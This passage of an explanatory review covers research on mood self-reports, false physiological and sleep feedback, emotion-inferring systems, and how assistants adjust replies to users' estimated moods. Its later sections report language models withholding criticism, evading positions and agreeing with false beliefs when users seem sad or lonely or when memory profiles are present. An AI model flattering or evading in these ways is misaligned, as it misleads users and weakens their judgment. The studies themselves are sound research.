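On the first day, people in the two-hour group overestimated their activity by about 15 minutes per hour. By the fourth day the error had shrunk to 12 minutes, and on the last day it was 14. Their movement, as measured by sensors, stayed roughly the same all week. Someone who saw only the reports could have concluded that these people became less active in the first half of the week, when their estimates had only become slightly more accurate.

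The five-minute group was even further off, by about 20 minutes per hour, but the researchers detected no systematic change in that error. For tracking someone over time, a large constant error is better than a smaller one that changes. Mood ratings may behave the same way, with "How do you feel right now?" giving a steadier record than "How was your week?" But this experiment tested memory for movement, and memory for mood may work differently.

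The steady sensor readings also suggest that a week of frequent questions had little effect on people's actual activity. But everyone in the study answered questions and wore a sensor, so the researchers couldn't rule out that people had become more active on the first day and stayed that way.

### Mood monitoring as a treatment

Doctors and app developers sometimes ask people to record their mood, hoping it will help them. For example, it might help a person with bipolar disorder notice the early signs of an episode of depression or mania (an abnormally elevated or irritable state) and act on them. In one survey, 41.6% of people with the disorder said they used an app related to mood or sleep.

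*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) is a review of randomised trials in which people monitored their mood at least weekly for three months or more. It covers eight trials with 1,230 participants. In bipolar disorder, symptoms were slightly lower in the monitoring groups, by 0.16 standard deviations for mania and 0.08 for depression, but both differences were compatible with no effect. In people with depression alone, the difference was 0.21 after six months and 0.25 after a year, but each figure comes from only two trials, and even the second was of borderline statistical significance.

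None of the eight trials tested monitoring by itself. In three of the bipolar trials, a nurse looked at people's data and contacted them if they seemed to be getting worse. Others added coaching, advice or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Astill Wright's team suggest that frequent mood assessment probably has no significant effect on mood, which would make it a safe way to measure outcomes. The trials can't show that, because they don't separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of the other support. If a nurse's calls improved symptoms by 0.2 and the daily ratings worsened them by 0.1, the trial would report a benefit of 0.1 and the harm from the ratings would go unnoticed.

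There are a few weak hints of harm. In two of the Danish bipolar trials, depressive symptoms tended to be worse in the monitoring group, although the difference could easily be due to chance. In one of the depression trials, three participants found the monitoring stressful. In other research, some patients said that recording their mood kept reminding them of their illness, while others said it helped them stay well.

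The Dutch trial ZELF-i came closer to testing self-reports alone, although it also gave patients personal feedback. Bastiaansen, Ornée and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of the efficacy of two add-on ecological momentary intervention modules*, added phone-based monitoring with this feedback to the usual treatment for depression. They had good reason to expect a benefit, because in an earlier trial with 102 depressed outpatients, feedback on people's activities and positive feelings had reduced symptoms more than usual treatment alone.

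ZELF-i showed little sign of such an improvement. In interviews, few participants said that their symptoms or behaviour had changed. But many felt they understood themselves better or had more control over their complaints, and the prompts gave some people without a regular job a daily routine. Participants also said that rating their mood mainly amplified whatever they were feeling at that moment, good or bad. This effect would be easy to miss in a trial that compares average symptoms over weeks, because the good and bad moments could cancel out.

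A trial comparing plain mood ratings with no ratings in people with depression would be more useful than any of these. MoodMonitor, a three-arm trial in this area, seems to have no published results.

### Why answering might change someone

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for these effects, and they don't all predict the same thing. The simplest is attention. A question about blood donation reminds people that they approve of giving blood, which makes them more likely to do it. In one experiment that Wilding and colleagues describe, questions about people's intentions made the relevant attitudes come to mind more easily, and this helped to explain what the people did next. But attention fades quickly, so it doesn't easily explain why another study found more blood donations 6 and 12 months after the questions. Wood and colleagues also estimated how strongly each of their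 116 tests would have brought favourable attitudes to mind, and the estimates explained less than 0.1% of the variation in results.

Another explanation is that people like to be consistent. Someone who has just said they will go for screening would feel uncomfortable about not going, and may go to avoid that discomfort. Wood's team also rated how much discomfort each study was likely to cause, and found no clear link between these ratings and the size of the effect.

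A study of bowel screening gave the consistency explanation more support. Some people received a questionnaire about screening, others the same questionnaire with an offer of £5 for returning it, and a control group a questionnaire on something else. The share who returned their screening kit was 97.8% with the plain questionnaire, 94.3% with the £5 offer and 94.5% in the control group. The money should have made no difference if the questionnaire worked by drawing attention to screening, but it could weaken the effect if people want to act consistently with their answers, because they can tell themselves that they answered for the £5 and needn't follow through. This is one result among many, however, and Wilding's team argue that different explanations may hold in different situations.

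Both accounts are about actions that people have views on, and people don't usually decide to be sad to stay consistent with a questionnaire. To explain changes in mood, psychologists look more to the effects of naming feelings. Doing this repeatedly might help people tell similar feelings apart and then deal with them better. The rise in emotional clarity fits the first part of this explanation, and two earlier studies also found that people got better at distinguishing their emotions. There is less evidence that they then deal with those emotions better. In Ottenstein and colleagues' experiment, people became surer of what they felt without feeling any better, and the ZELF-i interviews suggest the same. A week may be too short for greater emotional clarity to improve mood.

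The opposite worry is that questions cause *rumination*, which means going over bad feelings again and again without getting anywhere. In Eisele and colleagues' experiment, the number of prompts made no difference to how much students ruminated, although more questions should cause more rumination if questions cause it at all. But students are not the group of most concern. Conner and Reid found that people with signs of depression did better with fewer questions, and there are complaints from patients who dislike being reminded of their illness. Both would be expected if questions caused rumination.

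Finally, a person's standards may change while their mood stays the same. This could explain why students who felt more aware of their emotions rated their awareness lower. It may also explain some of the drift in reports of physical activity, as people perhaps revised their idea of what counts as active. It can't explain why more people came to give blood in some studies, since the blood bank counts donors without asking them anything.

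### From questionnaires to an assistant's check-ins

Suppose an assistant asks the woman with the difficult landlord to rate her mood every evening, stores the number and says nothing else. The students did something very similar, so the best guess is that the ratings would make little difference to her average mood over a week or two. She might get a clearer idea of what she feels. If she were seriously depressed, the guess about her mood would be much less certain, because the trials in depression and bipolar disorder always combined monitoring with other help.

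An assistant might also ask her, "Do you think you'll apply for that job?" The question-behaviour effect should be strongest for questions like this, which ask for a prediction. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 when people predicted what they would do and 0.12 when they stated an intention, although that difference could be due to chance. The effects were also larger for easy actions than for difficult ones, and applying for a senior job isn't easy. The medium may matter too. In Wilding and colleagues' review, the average effect was 0.23 for questions answered face to face and 0.10 for those answered on a computer or online. It isn't clear where a conversational assistant would fall between a web form and a person, and the reviewers finished their searches by 2018, before today's chatbots existed.

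A small effect can still change what many people do if a company has many users. If asking has an effect of 0.06, and half of all users would do something without being asked, then asking a million users would lead about 27,000 more of them to do it. If the registered trials are accurate, the number is closer to zero.

People also answer less often over time. In one of the bipolar trials, participants completed 78% of their daily check-ins in the first week and 47% in the sixteenth. An assistant that follows someone's mood for months will have many gaps in its record, and the gaps may not be random, because people could skip the question when they feel worst, or when they feel fine and are busy with other things. Ordinary users have less reason to keep answering than the participants in these studies, who had agreed to take part in research and many of whom were paid to answer.

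The timing and wording of the questions also differ. Researchers usually fix the schedule in advance and ask everyone the same thing, such as where they stand between "very unwell" and "very well". An assistant can ask "Are you still feeling low?" whenever a message sounds sad. That wording suggests an answer and reveals what the assistant thinks of the user. The experiments with neutral rating scales offer little guidance on how people react to such questions.

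Above all, the students' phones never responded to their ratings, so they had no reason to report a worse mood in the hope of a kinder reply, or a better one to avoid a lecture. When the woman tells an assistant that she rates how low she feels as 70 out of 100, it will probably reply, and the reply could easily matter more to her than picking a number.

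## Being told what one feels, and knowing one is tracked

When a user mentions a bad day, an assistant can answer with an estimate of the user's mood, such as "You sound more anxious than sad." This could change the user because moods are often vague. Someone with a tight chest and a deadline may not know whether she is anxious, tired or just busy, and may treat the assistant's statement as evidence. *Robot mirroring* (Perusquía-Hernández, Gómez Jáuregui and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible effects when a system wrongly tells people that they are angry. They may trust the system less, or they may become angry because of what it told them, which makes the estimate true.

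A simple way to model this is to suppose that she averages her own impression and the system's estimate, giving more weight to whichever she thinks is more precise:

combined = (x/σ² + y/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here x is her own impression, y is the system's estimate, and σ and τ are the errors she expects in each, respectively. Suppose she would rate how low she feels as 50 out of 100, give or take 20, and an app puts it at 80. If she believes the app is accurate to within 10 points, she ends up at 74. If she also trusts her own rating to within 5 points instead of 20, she ends up at 56. The formula uses the accuracy she believes the app has, so a bad estimate from a trusted app moves her just as far as a good one. If she then reports 74, the app will count that as support for its 80. All of this concerns what she believes about her mood, and the mood itself may or may not change with that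 belief.

### False heartbeats

In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins tested whether people use information about their bodies to work out what they feel. Male students looked at slides of nude women while listening to a recording that they thought was their own heartbeat. The recording sped up during some slides, and the students found the women in those slides more attractive. The usual explanation is that the students persuaded themselves. A man who hears his heart race looks for, and finds, something in the picture that could explain it.

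Later experiments often reproduced the effect but made this explanation less convincing. *False physiological feedback and emotion* (Beck, Elliott and colleagues, 1988) found the effect even when the false feedback lasted only five seconds, which earlier researchers had considered too short for people to search a picture for a cause. In *False autonomic feedback*, people looked at pictures of animals, and a tone rose in pitch during half of them. The rising tone generally made their ratings more extreme. With pleasant pictures, the effect was stronger in people who ignored the sound, and it didn't matter whether people had been told that the tone was a reading from their skin or a neutral noise. Some of the Valins effect may therefore come from a sound making a picture stand out, whatever people believe about their bodies.

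Strong feelings may also be harder to shift. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* partly repeated an experiment in which people looked at snakes while false heart sounds suggested that they weren't afraid. It found no significant difference in fear between these people and those who heard meaningless sounds, received no treatment, or heard sounds suggesting that snakes did affect them. Most people know whether they fear snakes, but how attractive they find a stranger in a photograph is more open to suggestion.

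EmotionCheck, a wristband that Jean Costa and colleagues described in 2016, used false heartbeats to give wearers the impression that their hearts were beating slowly during a stressful task. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025) reports that this reduced their anxiety. But the wearers may not have needed to believe anything about their hearts. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues told people who were about to give a speech that a wristband was measuring their blood pressure, and its slow vibration still calmed them.

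Accurate feedback has had less clear effects. In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback* (Kim, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025), 30 people watched frightening and funny film clips with vibrations that matched their heartbeat, with sham vibrations, or with none. The matching vibrations seemed to make the frightening clips less upsetting, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

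### False sleep scores

Sleep scores are closer to what a tracking app tells people, and people can't easily check them because they were asleep. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia a wrist motion sensor and a small bedside display. On three mornings the display showed a score, supposedly from the sensor, that the researchers had fixed in advance at either 1 (poor) or 4 (good). They didn't use the top score of 5 because people in a pilot test hadn't believed it.

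According to the sensor, people slept about as long before the bad scores (7.2 hours) as before the good ones (7.3 hours). But on the days with bad scores, they reported feeling sleepier, having more negative thoughts, paying more attention to signs of tiredness in their bodies, and doing more to protect themselves, such as cancelling plans or taking naps. Cancelling plans changes the day itself, and a person who stays home and naps may well sleep worse the next night. The results apply only to people who believed the scores, because the researchers left out six who didn't, more than a fifth of those who otherwise qualified.

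A larger experiment, *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), randomly assigned 63 people with insomnia to see a false sleep score, either good or bad, on a watch when they got up. By evening, those with the bad score felt less alert (a standardised mean difference of 0.79) and more tired (0.55), but the difference on a test of vigilance was only 0.12 and not significant. The score clearly changed how people rated their day, but it's less clear that it changed how well they functioned. With 63 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on vigilance.

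Other researchers did find an effect on performance. Massive Science, an online magazine, describes experiments in which researchers told people, regardless of the truth, that they had got a lot or very little REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur. Those told they had got little did worse on tests of attention and processing speed. A further study that guarded against people guessing its purpose had the same result.

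Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, randomly assigned 54 people without known sleep problems to receive an email with a sleep score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly calculated from a week of sleep diaries. Over the following week, the two groups didn't differ significantly in their sleep, their anxiety, or how much their minds raced at bedtime. Robson and colleagues suggest that good sleepers may be less affected by bad news about their sleep. But their participants averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire about sleep problems, almost the same as the 9.6 in Semler and Harvey's insomnia group, so many of them probably weren't good sleepers. It seems at least as likely that the two experiments had different results because Robson's participants received one email instead of a score every morning, and nobody asked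 them how tired they felt during the day.

### Systems that interpret emotions

In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues first surveyed 188 people about automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Respondents were strongly interested, and many expected such systems to measure their emotions objectively. One participant quoted in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) thought a device "could tell me about an emotion I don't know that I am feeling".

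Hollis and colleagues then gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measures *electrodermal activity*, small changes in how well skin conducts electricity when people sweat. Sweating increases with both stress and excitement, and companies that sell these sensors interpret the signal differently. The researchers showed the same kind of data to three groups, labeling it as a sign of being "alert and engaged" for one and "stressed" for another, and leaving it uninterpreted for the third. People felt more stressed when the data was labeled as stress and less stressed when it was labeled as engagement. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had access to information about their emotions that they lacked.

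This is probably the most relevant experiment for an assistant that comments on moods, because it varied only the interpretation. But it relied on what people said about their feelings. Someone who reads that she is stressed might become tenser, or she might feel the same and call it stress.

People may accept an estimate even when it has nothing to do with them. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three emotional events while a meter on the screen supposedly judged how positive or negative their writing was. The meter moved at random with every word of more than four letters and drifted towards one end over time. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 ("slightly accurate") on a scale from 1 to 7.

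Many users tested the meter by typing cheerful words and still didn't discover that it was random. Others made excuses for it. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another described a mixed week in fairly neutral terms and got a very negative reading. The week had been hard, and this person seemed to think the meter had detected the real mood behind the writing. The sample was tiny, and the researchers changed the design between the first four participants. A meter that drifts one way or the other will also match many people's overall mood by chance. The study shows that people can find a meaningless reading plausible, but it didn't test whether the reading changed how they felt.

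In *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025) gave people an emotion analysis that was at least meant to be accurate. In a simulated online discussion about abortion, 36 people saw an analysis of their own messages before posting, 28 saw one of other people's messages, and 39 saw neither. The analyses made people more aware of their emotions and reduced hate speech, although the effects were modest. People also expressed more anger, fear and sadness as a result, perhaps because the analysis intensified those feelings or because it made people more willing to write about feelings they already had. Su and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the opposite, in which people wrote more neutral posts once they could see emotional statistics about them. Of the 36 people who saw an analysis of their own messages, 58.3% appreciated it, but some doubted its accuracy.

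Researchers could test this with a chatbot by having it name each user's emotion, correctly for some and wrongly for others, and then measuring the emotion again. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) instead explores what people think of an AI system that rewrites their upsetting thoughts to be more hopeful. Participants wanted control over how it described their feelings. They disliked cheerful rewrites that denied what they felt, especially in the first person, as if they had written them themselves. They found encouragement easier to accept when it addressed them as "you". One participant saw the AI as a stranger, whose praise meant less than praise from someone they trusted.

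### When people believe the system

How much a tracker influences people seems to depend heavily on how sure they are of their own feeling. In Dritsa and Houben's study of smartwatch users, people trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain. Similarly, when Springer and Whittaker tested a version of the emotion meter that really analysed words, users thought it less accurate when its reading didn't match what they expected. The averaging formula predicts this pattern, which suggests that statements about moods will most influence people who find their moods hard to read. The effect of sleep scores could therefore be a poor guide to the effect of mood scores, because people can usually say something about their mood but can't watch themselves sleep.

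The apparent authority of the system matters too. Springer and colleagues describe KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personality from their social media posts. Some users trusted it over their own view of themselves, and one said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am". In its review of earlier work, *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) reports that feedback from an algorithm changes people's view of themselves more when they think it reflects their personality or interests than when they attribute it to something external, such as a software update. A note that an assistant compiled from months of a user's conversations would very likely seem to reflect that user's personality or interests.

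But people don't always defer. *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) mentions a study of emotion recognition in education in which students raised doubts about the technology's accuracy without being asked. People may have become more sceptical since the 2015 KnowMe study, or may be more sceptical when a school uses the system. Today's chatbots, though, are much better with words than any of these programs, so people may have more reason to believe them.

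People also accept an estimate more readily when they like it. Grill and Andalibi cite research in which people preferred wrong assessments that flattered them. Some of the smartwatch users worried when their data looked worse than they felt, and a few felt invalidated. But the complaints about cheerful rewrites show that people don't always welcome a pleasant message, and the insomnia pilot suggests that they reject excessive praise.

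An estimate can change what people do even when they know it's wrong. Dritsa and Houben describe a smartwatch that counted vibrations from construction work as steps and awarded its owner a badge for 30,000 steps. The owner wasn't wearing the watch, but felt motivated to walk another 5,000 steps for the next badge.

### Knowing that a system is watching

A user may react to being tracked without being told what the system infers. For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020), Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 social media users in the United States about software that infers emotions from what people post. Many found the idea invasive and scary, and associated it with losing control. They mainly expected to post less, write more vaguely, or leave the platform. In a British survey the paper describes, 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, and 8.2% were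 comfortable with it if the results could be linked to them.

Better accuracy may not reassure people. Grill and Andalibi also interviewed social media users. Many found accurate inferences uncomfortable, and some saw them as a threat to their agency and personal growth. The users wanted to know more about how the systems work, partly to challenge the results and partly to be more thoughtful about their behaviour online. If people use that knowledge to change what they post, the system will get a different picture of them, possibly a less accurate one.

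The participants in these interviews said what they expected to do, and Andalibi and Buss point out that people may not do what they say. All of the participants still posted about personal experiences, though several already had privacy concerns. The users who typed cheerful words to move the random meter are a small piece of evidence about actual behaviour. They were only playing with a new gadget, but users who want to give an assistant a certain impression could do the same.

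If the people who feel worst also worry most about what a system stores, they will mention their distress less often, and the system will underestimate it. It may then fail to offer help to the people who need it most. However, nobody in these interviews was using a chatbot, and some people may find it easier to confide in a machine than in their social media followers.

Researchers could measure how believing they are tracked affects users, separately from the tracking itself. They would tell a random half of users that an assistant keeps notes on their mood, and turn the notes on for a random half of each group. Comparing users who were told about the notes with users who weren't would show the effect of the belief, including among users whose assistant kept no notes. The experiment would deceive some participants, and researchers would need to tell them the truth afterwards.

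### Showing or hiding the estimate

If the woman from the opening example can't see the note that she "has been feeling low", she can't correct it, even once it is out of date. If the assistant shows it to her, she can object, but she may also start to see herself as someone who is low, or become more careful about what she tells the assistant. Language models often misread emotions, so many of the estimates the assistant showed people would be wrong.

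Showing people an estimate doesn't guarantee that they will correct it. KnowMe users could edit the personality profile, but they hesitated even when they disagreed with it. This is a problem for memory pages and for dashboards that display a model's guesses about the user, because designers may assume that users agree with whatever they leave unedited.

Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with a robot that mirrors the user's condition. It would look unwell when its owner was stressed, and the researchers hope that people who took care of it would start taking better care of themselves. They suggest that people may sometimes be better off not being fully aware of the measurements, particularly when these are unreliable. They have not tested the idea, and users would find it hard to dispute a diagnosis that was never stated.

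The experiments suggest some more modest precautions. Semler and Harvey didn't ask people how they had slept before showing the score, because they wanted the score to be believable. An assistant could do the reverse and ask the user how she feels before giving its estimate, so that she has her own opinion to compare with it. It could also mention what it noticed without interpreting it. "You've said twice this week that you slept badly" gives her less to adopt than "You're stressed", and she can easily check it.

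Explaining an estimate might also help. One version of Springer and Whittaker's working meter highlighted the words behind each reading, which led some users to notice its mistakes and trust it less. The meter was off by an average of about 16 points out of 100, so slightly less trust was probably appropriate.

Where the estimate appears also matters. People see a memory page only when they choose to open it, so they will read fewer statements about their mood there than if the assistant brings it up in conversation. But many users may never open the page, and those who don't won't correct anything on it.

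## Replies that depend on the user's estimated state

An assistant can also act on its estimate without mentioning it, as it did when the woman with the difficult landlord asked about the senior job. This adjustment could be good or bad for her. The best evidence that people can benefit when someone acts on an estimate of their state comes from psychotherapy, where a therapist receives the estimate.

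### When a therapist sees the estimate

In *progress feedback*, patients regularly fill in a standard questionnaire during treatment, and the results go to the therapist and sometimes to the patient. Simple systems show only the scores. More advanced ones compare them with the usual course of earlier patients and warn the therapist when someone is doing much worse than expected ("not on track"). Some also give the therapist tools for finding the cause, such as extra questions about the patient's motivation.

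*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies, not all of them randomised, with 21,699 patients. Symptoms improved slightly more with feedback, by a standardised mean difference of 0.15 (interval 0.10 to 0.20). This means the average patient with feedback improved more than about 56% of patients without it did. The effect was 0.17 for patients who were not on track. Feedback also slightly reduced drop-out.

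Feedback seems to work better when therapists also have tools for acting on it. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports effects of 0.35 to 0.49 for patients who were not on track and whose therapists had such tools. A warning alone may achieve little, and it can be demoralising if nobody explains what to do about it. Some studies of people with very severe disorders found no benefit from feedback and possibly harm.

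Therapists probably need the feedback because they are too optimistic. In one study that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists had to predict which of their 550 patients would get worse. They named three, but 40 got worse. But therapists also have to use the feedback. In a trial mentioned in the 2021 meta-analysis, only half of the therapists actively used it, and it helped only in that half.

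Some of the benefit may not be real. In most studies, the questionnaire that provides the feedback also measures the outcome, so patients may only have changed how they answer it.

Phone programmes called *just-in-time adaptive interventions* try to do something similar without a therapist. They estimate a person's state from questions or sensors and offer support when it seems most useful. There is some evidence that they work, but there are few high-quality randomised trials.

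In therapy, an estimate of the patient's state is useful largely because someone who can change the treatment learns bad news they would otherwise have missed. But chatbots tend to respond to an estimate of low mood by withholding bad news from the user.

### The same story from a stranger and from the user

In one Reddit post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone he disliked at college but keeps quiet about it, pushes the other jurors to convict, and celebrates the 18-year sentence. When researchers asked a language model to evaluate the narrator, it called his actions highly unethical and potentially illegal. When they sent the same post as a message from the user, the model replied that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When they added a line saying the user had been feeling sad lately, it replied that it was understandable to feel some satisfaction.

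The example comes from *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by Li, Menon and colleagues (2026). They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions.

Each model first commented on every post as the work of an unnamed third party, in response to five differently worded neutral requests. The majority verdict counted as the model's independent judgment. The model then received the post alone, as if the user had written it. GPT-4.1 classified the replies, and on a sample of 140 it agreed well with three human annotators. For the conflict posts, a reply counted as critical if it assigned the user any blame, so a critical judgment counted as withheld only if the reply assigned the user no blame at all.

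All seven models were less critical of the narrator when the narrator was the user. Llama 3.3 found fault with the narrator in 175 of the 200 conflict posts when the narrator was someone else, but in 81 of those 175 (46.3%) it found none when the narrator was the user. The reverse happened only once. The share of critical judgments that disappeared in this way was 40.6% for GPT-5 and 27.7% for Claude, the lowest of the seven.

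Part of the gap may come from a difference between the two requests. The first was for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so a model might have left out its opinion because nobody had asked for it. This explanation is weak for the conflict posts, because people post on that forum to ask for a verdict.

Li and colleagues also compare each model only with itself and don't establish which of its verdicts was right. Claude found fault with 94% of the narrators and Qwen 2.5, the smallest model, with 58%, so at least one of them must often have been wrong. If a model is too harsh on strangers, its softer reply to the user may sometimes be fairer.

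### One line about the user's mood

The next experiment avoids most of these problems. Each model again received the posts as messages from the user, this time with a system-level line describing how the user had been feeling. The researchers tried seven states and compared the replies with those the models gave to the same posts without the line.

Models withheld a larger share of their critical judgments when the user seemed lonely (12.9 percentage points more on average), distressed (10.3) or joyful (7.8). A model that otherwise withheld 35 of every 100 critical judgments would withhold about 48 if the user seemed lonely. Gemini had the largest increases, from 17.1 to 25.0 points depending on the state.

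Joy had 60% of the effect of loneliness, which is hard to explain if models spare only people who seem vulnerable. Perhaps any mention of feelings makes a model treat the conversation as personal, so that criticism would be rude. Or perhaps any fact about the user would have a similar effect. Li and colleagues' experiment can't separate these possibilities because it had no condition with a neutral line, such as "the user has been learning to cook".

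In response to the unpopular opinions, the models could agree, disagree or avoid taking a position. They avoided taking a position much more often when the user was described as sad, lonely, distressed or angry, and they generally gave these users fewer replies that fully endorsed an opinion the model had partly criticised before. Li and colleagues call this *evasive sycophancy*.

Gemini often restated the user's opinion and added that the issue was complex. DeepSeek told users that their feelings were valid, and GPT-5 asked questions that led away from the topic. Other replies addressed only the least controversial part of a post. For example, a user who complained about political hypocrisy might be told that online discussions can become heated.

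These models had criticised the same political opinion when it came from an anonymous poster, and they refused to take sides on it more often after reading that the user was unhappy. Such a refusal can be reasonable, but weakened scrutiny of this kind can count as sycophancy under the definition from Li, Barry and colleagues. Evasion may also be harder to notice than flattery because it looks balanced.

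The largest figures are based on few posts. When GPT-4o read that the user was angry, the share of its disagreements that changed to no position rose by 63.2 points, but it had originally disagreed with only about 38 of the 400 opinions.

The models also differed in which kind of information affected them. Claude's judgments changed little when a system-level line described the user's mood. Claude withheld more criticism when the user had mentioned their mood earlier in the conversation ("I've been feeling sad lately"), up to 16.0 points more for distress. A developer who tested only system-level lines, such as memory notes, could have concluded that the user's mood barely affected Claude's judgments.

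These results come from single replies to English-language Reddit posts. In a real conversation the user can object, and the effect might then grow or shrink. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the study, so its figures are a poor guide to how current assistants behave. The study still shows that one sentence about mood can change a model's verdict on something unrelated to mood.

### Does it matter what the profile says?

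A stored profile usually contains much more than the user's mood. Several studies have tested whether whole profiles make models more agreeable, but their results conflict on whether any effect comes from the profile's content.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each containing a claim labeled for validity. A model failed only if it didn't challenge a claim that needed correcting. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference.

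This apparently strong evidence that a profile's content matters comes from messages that the researchers generated to tempt a model into agreeing with one particular invented person, so the matching profile had an unusually good chance of making a difference. The effect also fell to 3.87 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions separated the profile from the message. Notes that an assistant loads at the start of a chat may therefore influence its first few replies most.

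Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, sending about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten conflicts adapted from r/AmItheAsshole, in which the forum had ruled against the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

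When Jain and colleagues added a memory profile distilled from a student's chats, the rate of sycophantic replies rose by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30%), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the student's full conversations instead changed the rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points, although the profile was just a summary of them. The researchers suspect that the wording around the profile explains part of the difference, because that prompt also told the model to personalise its reply.

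Two models behaved differently. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the conversations. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic with the conversations but did not change significantly with the profile. The Llama result is uncertain because the model produced gibberish after 38% of the conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

In the same study, conversations that had nothing to do with the student also made some models more agreeable, and a model with an accurate picture of a student's personality was not significantly more sycophantic than one without. This suggests that the content of a conversation has a limited effect on agreeableness. Political explanations, however, moved closer to a student's own views only when the model had correctly inferred those views.

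Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether sycophancy depends on who the user is. They took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic replies and repeated them with 20 user profiles. At least three-quarters of the profiles led to a sycophantic reply in 57.8% of cases, and a quarter or fewer did in only 5.5%. But when the researchers reversed the preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite side.

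These findings are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Suppose, hypothetically, that users ask a model whether renting is cheaper than buying. The model might slant its answer toward the stated preference of almost anyone whose profile includes one. The presence of a profile would then explain most of whether the answer is slanted, and the direction of the slant would depend on the profile's content.

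The table compares the effects of different kinds of added text. The measures differ between studies, so only comparisons within a study are safe.

| Study | Text added before the question | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of seven models | A line saying that the user has been lonely | +12.9 |
| | A line saying that the user has been joyful | +7.8 |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization*, average of 14 models | The matching user's profile | +6.97 |
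| | Someone else's profile | close to 0 |
| | A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The user's memory profile | +45 |
| | The user's own conversations | +12 |
| | Unrelated conversations | +9 |

In *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), the memory systems tested fetched stored notes even for unrelated questions. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention per word as the question. Attention here is a number that controls how strongly one piece of text influences the processing of another. A high value doesn't prove that the notes caused the bad replies, but it makes the effect of irrelevant notes less surprising.

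Notes about a user's mood can affect replies in ways the user can at least see and complain about. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an invented user asked what a balance sheet shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it correctly, then brought up the user's new baby, money worries and lack of sleep, and suggested counselling.

Missing information is harder to spot. Wang and colleagues also listed options that would be useful to a given person asking for advice. GPT-5.4's replies included 87.4% of them without a profile and 34.2% with one, and which options it dropped varied with attributes such as age, gender and physical health. Personalisation is meant to narrow the options somewhat, but the person could have used these. If the assistant tells the woman to wait for the next opening and never mentions that she could apply now and negotiate the hours, she will see nothing wrong with the reply.

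Nobody has compared a note like "has been feeling low" with a neutral note of the same length across many ordinary questions. Until somebody does, it is safest to assume that any personal note in the input can make a model more agreeable, and that a note about loneliness or distress makes this somewhat worse.

### Models trained to be warm

A developer can also make a model gentler with everyone, whatever it knows about them. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026 under a slightly different title), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained models to reply more warmly and tested them on questions with known answers. The warmer models made more mistakes, and the increase was larger when the user stated a belief in the question.

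Li and colleagues found that models were less accurate and agreed more often with a user's false belief when the message contained personal cues such as sadness. They also found that training models to be warmer strengthened this effect.

This experiment used factual questions, for which a wrong answer is not an improvement even if the user is sad. This fills a gap left by the Reddit studies, where a softer verdict might be an improvement because nobody can say for certain whether, for example, a poster was too hard on his sister.

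The finding is also consistent with Anthropic's steering experiments. Researchers edited the model's activity instead of training it, and warmth and agreement still increased together.

### What flattering replies do to people

The chatbot evidence so far in this section has come from models alone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied the people who receive the replies. Participants who got advice about a conflict from a sycophantic AI model were significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who got advice from a non-sycophantic one.

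In two studies, people also rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Users are therefore unlikely to correct the problem by complaining, and a company that trains on their ratings may make it worse.

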